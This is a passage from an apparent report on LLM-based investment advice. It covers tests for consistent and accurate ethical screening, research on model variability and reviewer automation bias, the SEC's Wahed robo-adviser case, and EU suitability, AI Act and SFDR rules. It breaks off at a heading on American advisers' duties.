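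Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, ran both checks on seven models. They used 100 everyday choices between two options, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. They repeated each prompt ten times, then reworded it, swapped the order of the options and asked which option was worse. The number of recommendations that changed at least once ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The models' confidence was a poor predictor of whether their recommendations would change. Two models reported 100% confidence about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their answers.

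Some of those choices were probably close to a tie, and in those cases a changed answer is not an error. Similarly, a company that appears in the portfolio in some runs but not others is probably a borderline case, which a person should review.

A second model is most useful for judging companies one by one under the approved rules. If one model excludes a utility under the client's rule and the other keeps it, the rule may need clarifying. If both models choose freely, their portfolios will differ for many reasons. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) compared several older models, and the highest overlap in recommended stocks between any two was 0.39. The risk audit described earlier also found more agreement among one model's answers than between different models.

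For the fifth check, the firm might delete "no weapons" and change nothing else. If arms makers are 2% of the index, $4,000 of their shares should return to the account, and every other holding should shrink by 2%, so a $2,000 holding becomes $1,960. If an airline comes back as well, the system has tied the weapons rule to the climate rule. An optimiser may properly change other holdings too, so it is best to compare the lists of permitted companies before it sets the weights. If the portfolio doesn't change, the system is probably ignoring the preference. *One Size Fits None* found that letting the model search the web made it less likely to ignore clients' circumstances, but gaps remained.

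*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to risk. The study described 800 real American households to seven recent models and changed only the answer to one question about willingness to take risk, using answers the same person had given two years apart. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. On a $200,000 portfolio, changing that one answer would therefore shift the recommended amount in stocks by $48,000 to $70,000 on average.

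The models were responding to the right input, but people don't answer that question very reliably. Bakshi and colleagues tried three remedies. Warning the models that such answers are unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also raised the recommended share in stocks from 4% to 22% for people who had refused to take any risk. Adding the client's answers to three questions about specific investments reduced the movement by 1.5 to 5.4 points for six of the seven models, but lowered the average recommended share in stocks by 6 to 12 points. Asking the client about the changed answer worked much better. When a scripted client said they had picked the wrong statement, one clarifying question cut the average movement from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded fully when the client confirmed a real change. Real clients will give vaguer replies than the scripted one, but a firm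 that finds one answer moving this much money should still ask the client about it again.

The planted companies should include both obvious cases and traps. The firm could invent companies with 40%, 5.1%, 4.9% and no weapons revenue, one whose weapons revenue is left blank, one that owns a missile maker, and a software company with nearly the same name as an arms maker. Invented companies won't have appeared in the model's training data. If the screen catches all of 20 planted offenders, the firm can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 14% of similar companies. If it catches all of 60, that limit falls to 5%.

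The last check needs a record for each company, whether the account holds it or not. An entry might read: "Jet-engine maker, excluded. Weapons revenue 15%, limit 5%. Annual report for 2025, page 112, read on 3 March 2026." This record is worth keeping even where a firm's legal record-keeping duties don't cover it, because small error rates add up. If each of 50 holdings has an independent 1% chance of resting on a wrong fact, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

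For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies from official documents, then checked 77,272 claims in the memos against those documents. Fewer than 2% of each agent's claims contradicted the documents, but 37% to 41% of each agent's memos contained at least one such claim. The mistakes included events from the wrong period, figures with the wrong sign, numbers from a neighbouring row and confusion between similar financial terms. OpenAI's Codex also wrote 132 times that a company hadn't disclosed a figure when it had. In a weapons screen, that error could cause an arms maker to be treated as a company with missing data.

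Another LLM may not be reliable enough to do the tracing. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, found that recent models have serious difficulty detecting such errors. Ordinary code can at least confirm that a cited figure appears in the cited document and falls on the right side of the limit.

### Measuring overlap

Several of these checks require comparing two portfolios. A simple way to measure their overlap is to take the smaller of each company's two weights and add these up across all companies. If a company makes up 4% of one portfolio and 1% of the other, it adds 1 percentage point to the overlap. Suppose two portfolios each hold shares in 50 companies in equal amounts, and 35 of the companies are in both. Each company has a weight of 2%, so the overlap is 35 × 2% = 70%. If each portfolio is worth $200,000, $140,000 of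 each is invested in the same companies.

A different measure, the Jaccard overlap, divides the number of shares in common by the number that appear in either portfolio. Here it is 35 ÷ 65, or 54%, so a firm that reports an overlap has to state which measure it used. For comparison, two portfolios of 50 shares picked at random from a list of 500 would have about five in common, or 10% of each portfolio.

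High overlap between portfolios shows that a system is consistent, but not that it is correct. A program that misreads "no weapons" as a request for high ESG ratings could produce the same portfolio, including an arms maker, every time. Portfolios with low overlap can also both be right. If 300 companies meet the client's rules, for example, there are many suitable lists of 50. For a client with exclusions, the number of holdings that break a rule therefore matters more than the overlap, and it should be zero.

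*Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) shows that a program's recommendations can agree closely with a reference portfolio and still often break the rules. The researchers ran five simple programs, standing in for advisers, through 120 scenarios and measured how often each obeyed the rules, how similar its answers were from run to run, and how well they agreed with the reference portfolio. The program that agreed best, with a score of 0.94, picked the same shares in every run but obeyed all the rules in only 58% of runs, mainly because it split orders in ways that cost the client extra fees. The researchers built it to fail this way, so the result shows that the problem is possible, not that it is common.

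They also tested two real models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in 24 deliberately awkward scenarios. The models gave valid answers in 60% and 53% of runs. Writing the rules out in the prompt made hardly any difference, but when ordinary code did the fee arithmetic, valid answers rose to 100% and 99%. This is good evidence for letting an LLM interpret the client's wishes and leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code.

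### Testing and training advice systems on clients' preferences

Researchers scoring an adviser against a client's preferences have to decide what counts as a preference. Purchases are easy to observe, but people may buy on impulse. A client who objects to weapons might once have bought a defence fund on a friend's tip, and a system that learned from past trades would treat that purchase as a preference.

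*Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) scored seven models on both. Ten people filled in a questionnaire and then bought shares in a 30-day simulation with ten American companies. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much that person disliked price swings and large falls. They turned the records into 230 test cases with simulated conversations and asked the models to rank the ten shares for each one.

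| Model | Fit with the person's estimated risk preferences (1 = perfect) | Top-ranked share was the one the person bought |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.73 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 36% |
| XuanYuan3 70B, trained on financial text | 0.92 | 54% |

XuanYuan3 was the best at predicting what people would buy, but tied for the lowest score on fitting their estimated preferences. Including the earlier conversation worsened its fit and improved GPT-5.2's. These differences in fit are small, and the sample was only ten people. The models' rankings also matched recent price rises about as closely as they matched the estimated preferences, so a model could have scored well just by favouring whatever had recently risen in price. The test covers only risk, so checking whether a model follows a client's ethical preferences would require something like the planted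 companies.

Larger tests usually need an LLM to mark the answers. *ShiJianBench* (2026), which simulates conversations between Chinese fund advisers and their clients, uses one to check compliance and score the quality of the advice, including how personalised it is. Experts revised the marking guidelines, and the researchers compared the model's marks with people's. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), 15 people each compared ten pairs of personalised answers. An LLM judge agreed with them 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be good enough to compare two systems over thousands of conversations, but not to approve one client's portfolio.

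Researchers have also begun to train models on people's preferences, though with the modest aim of making product descriptions clearer. For *Human Preference Alignment in Financial Advice*, they collected people's ratings of how clear real descriptions were, generated 25,000 variations and used a classifier's clarity scores to train a model. The descriptions became easier to understand. This could help with the first check, where the client has to understand the rules, but a clear description of the wrong portfolio might also make the client more likely to accept it.

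### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The human review that firms often promise in response to worries about AI may not be thorough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. People with this bias follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the system didn't flag. For example, a reviewer who looks only at flagged companies would miss an arms maker that the screen had failed to flag.

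The evidence for automation bias is mixed, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Experts doing work close to their real job showed much less bias or none, which is encouraging for firms that employ trained reviewers and give them enough time.

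The explanation reviewers see affects which errors they catch. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 British adults five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong. When the explanation only listed the data available to the algorithm, 92% of people caught a decision that used false information about the applicant, but only 51% objected when the algorithm had ignored something important, such as an income of £280,000. With a fuller explanation that included the exact decision rule, about 31% objected to that second kind of error, although people who saw it felt more confident. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may have checked whether the algorithm followed its rule rather than whether the rule made sense. These were members of the public, but a professional could make the same mistake with a weapons screen, confirming that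 4% is below the limit without checking whether the 4% includes a missile subsidiary.

Reviewers seem to do better when the evidence is easy to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on a machine's mistakes if they had to decide before seeing its answer. The choice of cases to review also matters because, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out, reviewers can oversee only the outputs that reach them.

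For each company, the reviewer should see the client's original words, the approved rule and the passage that contains the figure, with its date. They should reach a verdict before seeing the program's. They should review the borderline companies, some that clearly passed and a few planted ones, which also show whether the reviewer is paying attention.

Clients may trust a human-reviewed portfolio more than the review justifies. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran a field experiment at a large German savings bank, where bankers had the final say over an AI's advice on investing in personal loans. The bankers' changes left the average quality of the advice about the same, but customers followed it more than advice labelled as coming from the AI alone, particularly for riskier loans. A second experiment linked this mainly to emotional trust, not to a belief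 that the advice was better. The extra trust made these customers better off because the advice was good, but it would make clients worse off if a banker had approved a bad portfolio.

### What changes after the purchase

A portfolio that passes every check can stop matching the client's wishes without a single trade.

| What changes | Example | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| A company's activities | A maker of aircraft parts buys a missile company | A takeover, a new division or a large contract in a barred activity |
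| The data | A provider corrects a company's weapons revenue from 2% to 7% | Any correction that takes a company across a limit |
| Prices | Shares rise by half and go from 50% of the account to 60% | A 40% fall in shares would now cost more than the client agreed to lose |
| The client's views | The client becomes a pacifist, or retires early | A yearly question, and any big change in the client's life |
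| The model | The provider replaces it with a new version | Any change of model, prompt or data supplier |

In the price example, $100,000 in shares has become $150,000, and a 40% fall would now cost $60,000 instead of $40,000. The client is also richer and may be happy to raise the limit, but that should be their decision.

A client may give a new answer without having changed their mind. In the survey that Bakshi and colleagues used, 41% of people gave a different answer about risk two years later, yet the average hardly changed. The 2008 financial crisis happened between the two interviews, so some people's views had surely changed. The firm should ask the client what changed before it trades.

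Model changes are easy to miss because the client sees the same website as before. Vardi and Sedoc lost access to two of the models they tested before they finished their study. *Beyond accuracy* recommends comparing runs on pinned versions, which are exact releases that don't change. When the provider withdraws a pinned version, the firm can run the planted companies and a set of old client requests through its replacement and see which verdicts differ.

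Correcting the portfolio too often is expensive. Suppose a firm reruns the invented client's prompt every year and trades to match the result. If the new portfolio overlaps the old one by 70%, the firm sells $60,000 of shares and buys $60,000 of others, which costs $180 if each trade costs 0.15% of its value. If the shares it sells originally cost $48,000, the client also owes tax on a $12,000 gain, or $1,800 at a 15% rate. Together, these cost almost $2,000, even though neither the client's wishes nor the companies have changed. It makes more sense to check the existing holdings against the approved rules and trade only when a holding fails one.

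How quickly to act depends on what has gone wrong. If a company in the portfolio buys a missile maker, a client who wrote "no weapons" will probably want to sell at once and pay the tax. A company whose figure rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, just over a 5% limit, is less urgent, and it may be back at 4.9% next year. To avoid repeatedly selling and rebuying it, the firm can sell when the figure goes above 5% and not buy again until it is below 4%. The firm should agree this with the client beforehand, along with how much tax the client is willing to pay to sell promptly.

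Ordinary drift in the weights can wait longer. Barbieri and colleagues explain that trading costs create a range around the target within which it is best not to trade. They calculate the smallest sensible order by dividing the fixed fee by the share of the order the client is willing to lose to it. With a $2.50 fee and a 1% tolerance, the minimum is $250. If there is no trading fee, this minimum no longer applies, but tax still does. In their test of 17 shares from 2021 to June 2026, periodic rebalancing lowered the yearly return from 20.7% to 18.8%. One basket over five years is too little evidence to show whether rebalancing usually lowers returns. The better reason to rebalance is to keep risk at the level the client agreed to.

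### The Wahed case

The SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022) describes a robo-adviser that promised this kind of upkeep and didn't provide it. Wahed Invest, based in New York, sold ordinary investors portfolios that complied with Islamic law. By March 2021 it managed $147 million for 15,161 clients, an average of less than $10,000 each. It charged 0.79% a year on accounts below $100,000 and 0.49% on larger ones.

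From September 2018 to July 2019, Wahed told clients that it "continuously monitors and periodically rebalances" each portfolio, and advertised "Zero Rebalancing Fees". The SEC found that it had no rebalancing policy and did no rebalancing in that time. None of the seven checks would have revealed this, because they test only the portfolio a firm builds. A reviewer would have had to look for rebalancing trades.

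Wahed also announced two funds of its own, the "Wahed S&P Shariah Fund" and the "Wahed S&P Dividend Growth Fund", but neither existed. Clients owned individual shares, without the legal protections that come with a registered fund.

In July 2019 Wahed launched a real exchange-traded fund. In the days before, it sold its clients' individual shares, then put more than $13 million of their money into the fund as its initial capital. It hadn't told them that it had a financial interest in the fund, that it would collect extra fees from some of their accounts, or that their money would make the fund more attractive to other investors. It disclosed these conflicts in a regulatory document dated 31 July, after it had moved the money, but didn't mention them in two emails to clients in August. A client could have approved of every company in the fund and still objected to how Wahed used their savings.

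Wahed also advertised that it would "go the extra mile to ensure your wealth is pure", and gave each client a yearly report on how much income to give away as purification. But it had no written procedures for ensuring that holdings continued to comply with Islamic law, or for calculating the purification amounts. Its screens included limits on debt, and a company that met them when its shares were bought could exceed them later. If 3% of a company's income is forbidden and it pays a client $100 in dividends, the client might give away $3, but Wahed needed a method for deciding which income counts as forbidden and which year's accounts to use.

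Wahed settled in February 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. It accepted a censure, an order to stop the violations and a $300,000 penalty. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its marketing, its conflicts of interest and its procedures for Shariah compliance and purification, and to adopt the consultant's recommendations. Wahed had to send a copy of the order to everyone who had been a client during those eleven months. When the SEC announced the case, its official Adam Aderton stressed that a robo-adviser needs written procedures to keep it from "deviating from its claimed investment process" (SEC, 2022).

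## What European Union rules require

In the European Union, a firm that builds portfolios with AI owes its clients the same duties as one that employs human advisers. Most of these duties come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, which requires advice and managed portfolios to be suitable for the client. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) set out how firms should meet this requirement. The guidelines are not law, but firms and national regulators must make every effort to comply with them.

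### From the first question to the record

Before giving advice or managing a portfolio, a firm must collect information about the client's investing experience, financial situation and objectives, including risk capacity and risk tolerance. It can ask fewer questions about a simple product than about a complex one, but the product still has to be suitable.

ESMA warns firms not to rely on clients' self-assessments. Firms should ask how much a client would be willing to lose over a given period, rather than whether the client feels comfortable with risk. They should also look for contradictions, such as a cautious attitude to risk combined with an ambitious goal. If the invented client wanted $800,000 in 20 years but wouldn't accept a loss of more than $20,000, the firm would have to raise the conflict with them.

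Next, the firm works out which investments suit the client financially. Only then should it look among them for ones that meet the client's sustainability preferences. Suppose the client has $200,000 to invest and would accept a loss of $40,000, and the firm's only weapons-free portfolio is entirely in shares. A 40% fall would cost the client $80,000, so the firm can't recommend that portfolio for the whole $200,000, however well it fits the client's ethics.

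If no suitable product meets the client's sustainability preferences, the client can adapt them. A firm that gives advice can recommend a product that doesn't meet the original preferences only after the client has done this. The change applies only to that recommendation and leaves the client's general profile as it was. A firm that manages a portfolio should settle this when it agrees the mandate, the document that sets out the investment strategy, and record the client's decision there. Clients can't adapt the financial criteria in this way, so a firm must not recommend a product whose potential losses exceed what the client can afford.

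It is unclear where "no weapons" fits among the EU's three kinds of sustainability preference. For the adverse-impact kind, ESMA suggests that firms could ask which economic activities the client wants to exclude, including those that conflict with the client's ethical views. The activities must be linked to one of the official adverse impacts, as coal production easily is. But the weapons indicator covers only controversial weapons such as landmines, so a ban on ordinary missiles may not fit.

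A firm could instead treat the weapons ban as one of the client's investment objectives. That would arguably protect the client better, because products must meet the client's objectives and the procedure for adapting preferences doesn't apply to objectives. The guidelines don't settle the point, and a religious objection to interest raises the same difficulty. Writing the exact ban into the mandate avoids much of the doubt, since a portfolio manager can then check each investment against the agreed strategy.

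Clients who answer "no" to the sustainability question, or don't answer it, count as "sustainability-neutral". The firm may recommend them products with or without sustainability features. This is reasonable for someone who has no opinion, but a client who wants ethics left out could still end up with a green fund.

The firm must also keep records that show why it recommended, bought or sold each investment. The records should cover how it interpreted the client's answers to define a risk profile, any later change to that profile, and the reasons for adapting a sustainability preference. ESMA wants the records to help reveal failures, so a file containing only the final portfolio is not enough.

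Before a firm switches a client's investments, it has to analyse whether the expected benefits exceed the costs. If the client has an individual mandate, the firm should normally do this analysis for that client alone. A firm that reran the invented client's prompt every year, at a cost of almost $2,000 in the earlier example, would struggle to show a benefit if neither the client's wishes nor the companies had changed. Selling shares in a company that had just bought a missile maker would be easier to justify, because non-financial benefits can count.

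The firm can't pass responsibility for any of this to the client. It shouldn't ask clients to confirm that an investment is suitable, and a disclaimer doesn't reduce its duties. An EU firm therefore couldn't rely on a clause like the one in Public's American brochure, which makes the user responsible for supplying all the relevant context.

### Extra expectations for robo-advice

ESMA defines robo-advice as advice or portfolio management that a firm provides, wholly or partly, through an automated or semi-automated system that clients use. An LLM that interviews clients fits this definition even if a human adviser approves the result.

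Such a firm should explain exactly how much people are involved and whether the client can ask to speak to one. It should tell clients that their answers directly affect the recommendation, and say whether it also uses other information, such as their existing accounts. It should also explain how and when it will update their information.

The questions need particular care because there may be nobody to notice that a client is confused. ESMA suggests pop-up explanations, human help by email or phone, and automatic warnings when answers conflict.

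Firms that use automated tools to assess suitability should also document what their algorithms do, write a test plan and keep the test results. They should control and record changes to the algorithms, and be able to detect errors and suspend advice if necessary. This applies even when the client deals with a human adviser instead of directly with the software.

Under ESMA's guidelines, the staff who design the tools should understand the rules behind the algorithms and be able to review the advice. The guidelines date from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and this expectation suits a decision tree better than an LLM because a reviewer can follow each answer in the tree to its result. An LLM may give a plausible explanation that doesn't show how it reached its verdict. The combined design described earlier, in which an LLM drafts rules and ordinary code applies them, would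 fit the guidelines more easily because staff can read the rules and test the code.

In ESMA's view, tools that sort clients or products into broad groups are unfit for purpose. This is a problem for a service that puts every ethical client into one "sustainable" portfolio. ESMA also advises firms not to rely on a single data provider to classify products. Comparing providers can reveal that they disagree about a company's weapons revenue, though it won't show what the client wants.

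### What ESMA found at 245 firms

ESMA (2026) published a review of how 245 firms, mostly banks, apply the sustainability rules. Twenty-nine national regulators took part during 2024 and 2025. The firms had made progress since 2022, and many had more detailed questionnaires than at first, but practice varied widely between firms and countries.

Some firms asked only about the kinds of sustainable investment they sold. A client who wanted something else might not have had a chance to say so, and the firm would then have no record of the unmet demand.

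The minimum shares that clients could choose were often low, and only a few firms offered options up to 100%. Options for Taxonomy-aligned investments were frequently below 10%. Options for sustainable investments under the disclosure regulation started at 5–10%, though some firms went up to 50–75% or more. Firms said the low options matched the products they had available.

That explanation is understandable, but it reverses the procedure. Suppose the invented client wants at least 30% in green activities, or $60,000, but the highest option on the form is 10%. The client ticks 10%, the firm invests $20,000, and it records a perfect match. If the form had allowed 30%, the firm would have had to tell the client that it couldn't meet the preference and ask whether they wanted to adapt it.

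In some countries, certain firms recorded clients as having no preference if they expressed a general interest in sustainability but no detailed preferences. At the German savings bank described earlier, that practice would have erased almost two thirds of the preferences that clients stated under the new rules. The better solution in the guidelines is to consider any of the three kinds of investment, tell the client what sustainability features the chosen product has, and record that the client didn't want to be more specific.

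When clients stated no preference, some firms made the mistake of offering them only products without sustainability features, although the guidelines treat such clients as neutral.

Firms also differed in how they handled clients who chose more than one kind of preference. The invented client might ask for at least 10% in Taxonomy-aligned investments and for a portfolio that takes climate damage into account. A firm that treats these preferences as cumulative has to meet both, while one that treats them as alternatives could accept a portfolio with no Taxonomy-aligned investments. ESMA found that most firms didn't systematically tell clients which method they used.

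Most firms had automatic controls for cases where no product met the client's preferences. But some recommended a non-matching product before the client had adapted their preferences, and only mentioned the mismatch. Others applied a client's change to the whole profile without making clear that it would affect all future recommendations.

Records of these changes were often incomplete. Some firms kept only the final preference, without the original or the reason for the change. From these records, a regulator couldn't tell whether the client had changed their mind or the adviser had recorded the wrong answer, as many advisers did in the German mystery shopping study.

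ESMA doesn't report how many firms made each mistake, instead using words such as "some" and "a few". Its review is good evidence that these problems exist in several countries, but not of how common they are. The review also doesn't separate automated services from human advisers.

### Dialogue before enforcement

ESMA asked national regulators to talk to firms about the problems during the current transition rather than prioritise enforcement, except in cases of clear breaches or mis-selling. Its reasons included that the legal framework is complex, clients find its terms hard to understand, and product data is often incomplete. The EU is also revising the disclosure regulation, and ESMA wants to simplify the requirements and avoid unnecessary burdens in the meantime.

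These are good reasons not to punish a firm for slightly miscategorizing products, and not to make it rebuild a questionnaire it may soon have to replace. They are weaker reasons to excuse poor record-keeping or disclosure. A firm can save a client's original answer, and tell the client that it treats two preferences as alternatives, without waiting for new definitions.

The review relaxes ESMA's earlier advice in one respect. The guidelines allow an adviser to describe the firm's range of sustainable products only after the client has said they intend to adapt a preference. ESMA now accepts that firms could show clients the closest products available, as long as they explain how closely these match the client's preferences and let the client adapt them before the firm makes a recommendation. This is probably more helpful to clients, because it is hard to decide on a compromise without seeing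 it. It also gives firms more opportunity to steer clients towards the products they sell.

### How the duties apply to AI

ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (May 2024) applies these duties to firms that use AI in services for ordinary investors. The statement doesn't create separate duties for AI. A firm's management remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

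ESMA expects firms to be open about AI's role in investment decisions and to tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot. Managers need an appropriate understanding of how their firm uses AI, and staff need training in its risks as well as how to use it.

Firms should check information before it enters an AI system and review the output often enough to catch errors. They should test algorithms for accuracy, fairness and reliability in different market conditions, including extreme ones. For the invented client, the firm might check that the system keeps to the agreed loss limit after a 40% fall in share prices, and that it doesn't recommend a riskier portfolio when only the client's name changes. Testing should be more thorough where AI has more influence on the service. The statement doesn't set a minimum standard for passing these tests, so two firms could both comply while having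 very different error rates.

The firm also remains responsible when it buys the technology. It has to investigate suppliers and control the functions it outsources. Its records should cover the data sources, the algorithms, how the system reaches decisions and any modifications. A firm that rents an LLM therefore needs to know when the supplier replaces the model.

ESMA's statement covers AI tools that employees use without their managers' approval. A bank should have measures to control advisers who paste a client's words into ChatGPT and copy the answer into a recommendation, even if the bank never adopted ChatGPT. The adviser may also have disclosed personal data, and ESMA reminds firms to follow data protection law.

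### Is investment advice high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses, in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), doesn't include investment advice. The financial uses on the list are assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

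The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) support this reading. The Commission links the credit category to essential private services, meaning services people need to take a full part in society or improve their standard of living. It counts bank accounts and mortgages as essential, but not buying stocks and securities. It also excludes insurance-based investment products from the insurance category.

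This distinction concerns access to a service. Someone who can't get a mortgage may struggle to find a home, while someone who can't get a share portfolio can leave their money in the bank. An unsuitable portfolio could still cost the hypothetical client tens of thousands of dollars, but MiFID II already deals with that risk.

A bank could still come under the high-risk rules if it used one system for several purposes. The European Commission excludes software that assesses whether a product is suitable from the credit category, provided the result plays no part in judging the client's creditworthiness. If the bank also designed the system to help decide on mortgages, that use would be high-risk, and the extra duties would apply to the credit assessment but not to the investment advice.

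The draft guidelines aren't binding. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The wording could change, but guidelines can't add investment advice to a list in the Act.

Other parts of the AI Act do apply. Since 2 August 2026, its transparency rules have required that people be told when they are interacting with AI (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). This largely repeats what ESMA already expected of investment firms. The Act also bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities (European Commission, *AI Act* overview). A chatbot that used a confused pensioner's fears to sell a risky product might break that ban as well as MiFID II.

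Firms must also support their staff's AI literacy. Since an amendment in July 2026, they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The suitability guidelines are more demanding, since they expect staff who work on an advice tool to understand it.

The same amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's timetable *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. The main dates are as follows.

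| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for an investment adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including the one on harmful manipulation | Applies to the adviser's AI like any other |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure of AI interactions, and enforcement | Clients should know when they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A transparency rule for certain systems that generate content and were on the market before August, and new bans | May affect the company that supplies the LLM |
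| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring | None, unless the system also does one of these |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | None |

Enforcement may start slowly. National authorities gained their powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026) notes that an authority cannot use them until its member state has set it up.

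### Reform of the disclosure regulation

The Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) governs what firms must tell investors about sustainability. The European Commission proposed a major revision in November 2025. DLA Piper's *Revising the SFDR* (2026) lists the problems the revision is meant to solve: excessive complexity, information of little use to investors, and inconsistent practice. Firms have treated two of the regulation's disclosure articles as quality labels, although neither sets the criteria a label would need.

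The revision would introduce three formal categories with minimum criteria. Broadly, Sustainable is for products that pursue environmental or social goals, Transition is for those investing in companies or activities on their way to becoming sustainable, and ESG Basics is for products that take ESG factors into account in a less demanding way.

The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, set out its position in June 2026. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) supports deleting the definition of "sustainable investment", which firms have interpreted in widely different ways. The criteria for the categories would include the ideas behind the definition, such as contributing to a goal and doing no significant harm.

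The Council of the European Union also doesn't want the EU's sustainable finance rules to stop money from going to the defence industry. A client who objects to weapons therefore can't assume that a fund in the Sustainable category excludes arms makers.

Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy of the liberal Renew group presented a draft report to the European Parliament's economic affairs committee on 3 June, and the committee planned to vote in mid-July. Investment Week reported that Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November. Both institutions still have to adopt the text before it becomes law, and the existing regulation applies until the new one takes effect.

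The questions advisers ask come from MiFID II's detailed rules, which the EU would have to update separately. ESMA expects the reform to require this update. Until then, firms must keep asking about the three current kinds of preference.

### A portfolio built for one client

The Council's text would remove both investment advice and portfolio management from the SFDR. The Council reasons that advisers help clients choose products rather than create them. Portfolio managers do build portfolios, but they follow one client's mandate rather than designing and marketing a product for a group of people.

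The SFDR currently treats an individually managed portfolio as a financial product, so a manager who promotes its environmental features has to make the disclosures the regulation requires. If the final law keeps the Council's exclusion, the invented client's portfolio would no longer need those disclosures or have to meet the criteria for one of the three categories. MiFID II would still require the manager to follow the mandate and describe the service fairly.

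This could suit a client with unusual values. No standard category covers "no weapons, no lenders and no heavy polluters", and the client would learn more from a precise mandate than from a general label. But the client would lose a standard document for comparing managers. A firm could also write a vague mandate, such as "we consider environmental factors", which would give the client little to check the portfolio against.

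The effect of exempting the manager would depend on what the portfolio holds. If the manager buys funds, each fund could still have an SFDR category and its own disclosures. The company shares in a direct indexing account don't have SFDR categories, so the exemption would remove one layer of disclosure from an account whose holdings are uncategorised. ESMA found that firms use very different data and methods to assess investments outside the SFDR, and suggested that this area needs further legislation.

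### The Retail Investment Strategy

In 2023 the Commission proposed a separate package, the Retail Investment Strategy, to change how firms sell investments to the public. It would amend MiFID II among other laws, so it could affect the suitability process directly. In May 2026 ESMA still treated it as pending, and cited it and the SFDR reform as reasons for regulators to be flexible. In the meantime, ESMA accepts simpler ways of categorising products, as long as firms apply them consistently, document them well and can still assess suitability properly.

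### What the firm must ask, tell and record

Suppose the invented client lives in the EU and wants a firm to manage the $200,000 with the help of an LLM. The table includes both legal duties and what ESMA expects. Neither the law nor ESMA calls for the questions about weapons thresholds, but the firm can't write a mandate that matches the client's words without asking them.

| Subject | Ask | Tell the client | Record |
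|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Nothing | That an AI is asking the questions, what part it plays in choosing investments, and how to reach a person if the firm offers this | The system, its data sources and any later changes |
| Finances | Income, savings, debts, family, job security, investing experience and what the money is for | Why the firm needs the answers, and that the firm is responsible for judging suitability | The answers and how the firm interpreted them |
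| "I don't want big losses" | How many dollars the client would accept losing, and over what period | How much the portfolio could lose in a severe downturn | The agreed limit and the resulting risk profile |
| "Nothing that wrecks the climate" | Which of the EU's three options the client wants, if any, with minimum shares or kinds of damage, and how much of the portfolio they should cover | What the options mean in plain words, and whether several choices apply together or as alternatives | Each choice, including a decision not to be more specific |
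| "No weapons" | Which weapons and what kinds of involvement, and above what share of revenue | Whether the firm can apply the ban to every holding, including funds | The exact rule, in the mandate |
| A preference the firm can't meet | Whether the client wants to adapt it | Why the firm can't meet it, and how close the nearest option comes | The original preference, the reason and the new version |
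| Later changes | Whether the client's circumstances or wishes have changed | Any change to their risk profile | Each trade and the reason for it |

ESMA advises a firm not to ask clients about their sustainability preferences again if it has recent answers and no good reason to think they have changed. But the firm should be suspicious if a client's profile changes just before a recommendation that the old profile would have ruled out.

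Suppose the firm can exclude arms makers from the client's shares, but its only bond fund excludes only controversial weapons. The firm should explain this before the client signs the mandate. If the client agrees to an exception, the record might read: "Client asked for no weapons of any kind. We have no bond fund that meets this. Client accepted a fund that bars only controversial weapons, for up to $100,000. The full ban still applies to all shares." If the client refuses, the firm has to leave the fund out.

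## What American and British rules require, and where chatbots fall outside them

Neither the United States nor Britain requires every firm to ask clients about their ethics, as the EU does. But if a client volunteers an ethical instruction and the firm accepts it, the firm generally has to follow it. That protects people who use an adviser. The company behind a general chatbot may owe its users much less, even when the chatbot's answer looks just like an adviser's.

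### What American advisers and brokers owe a client

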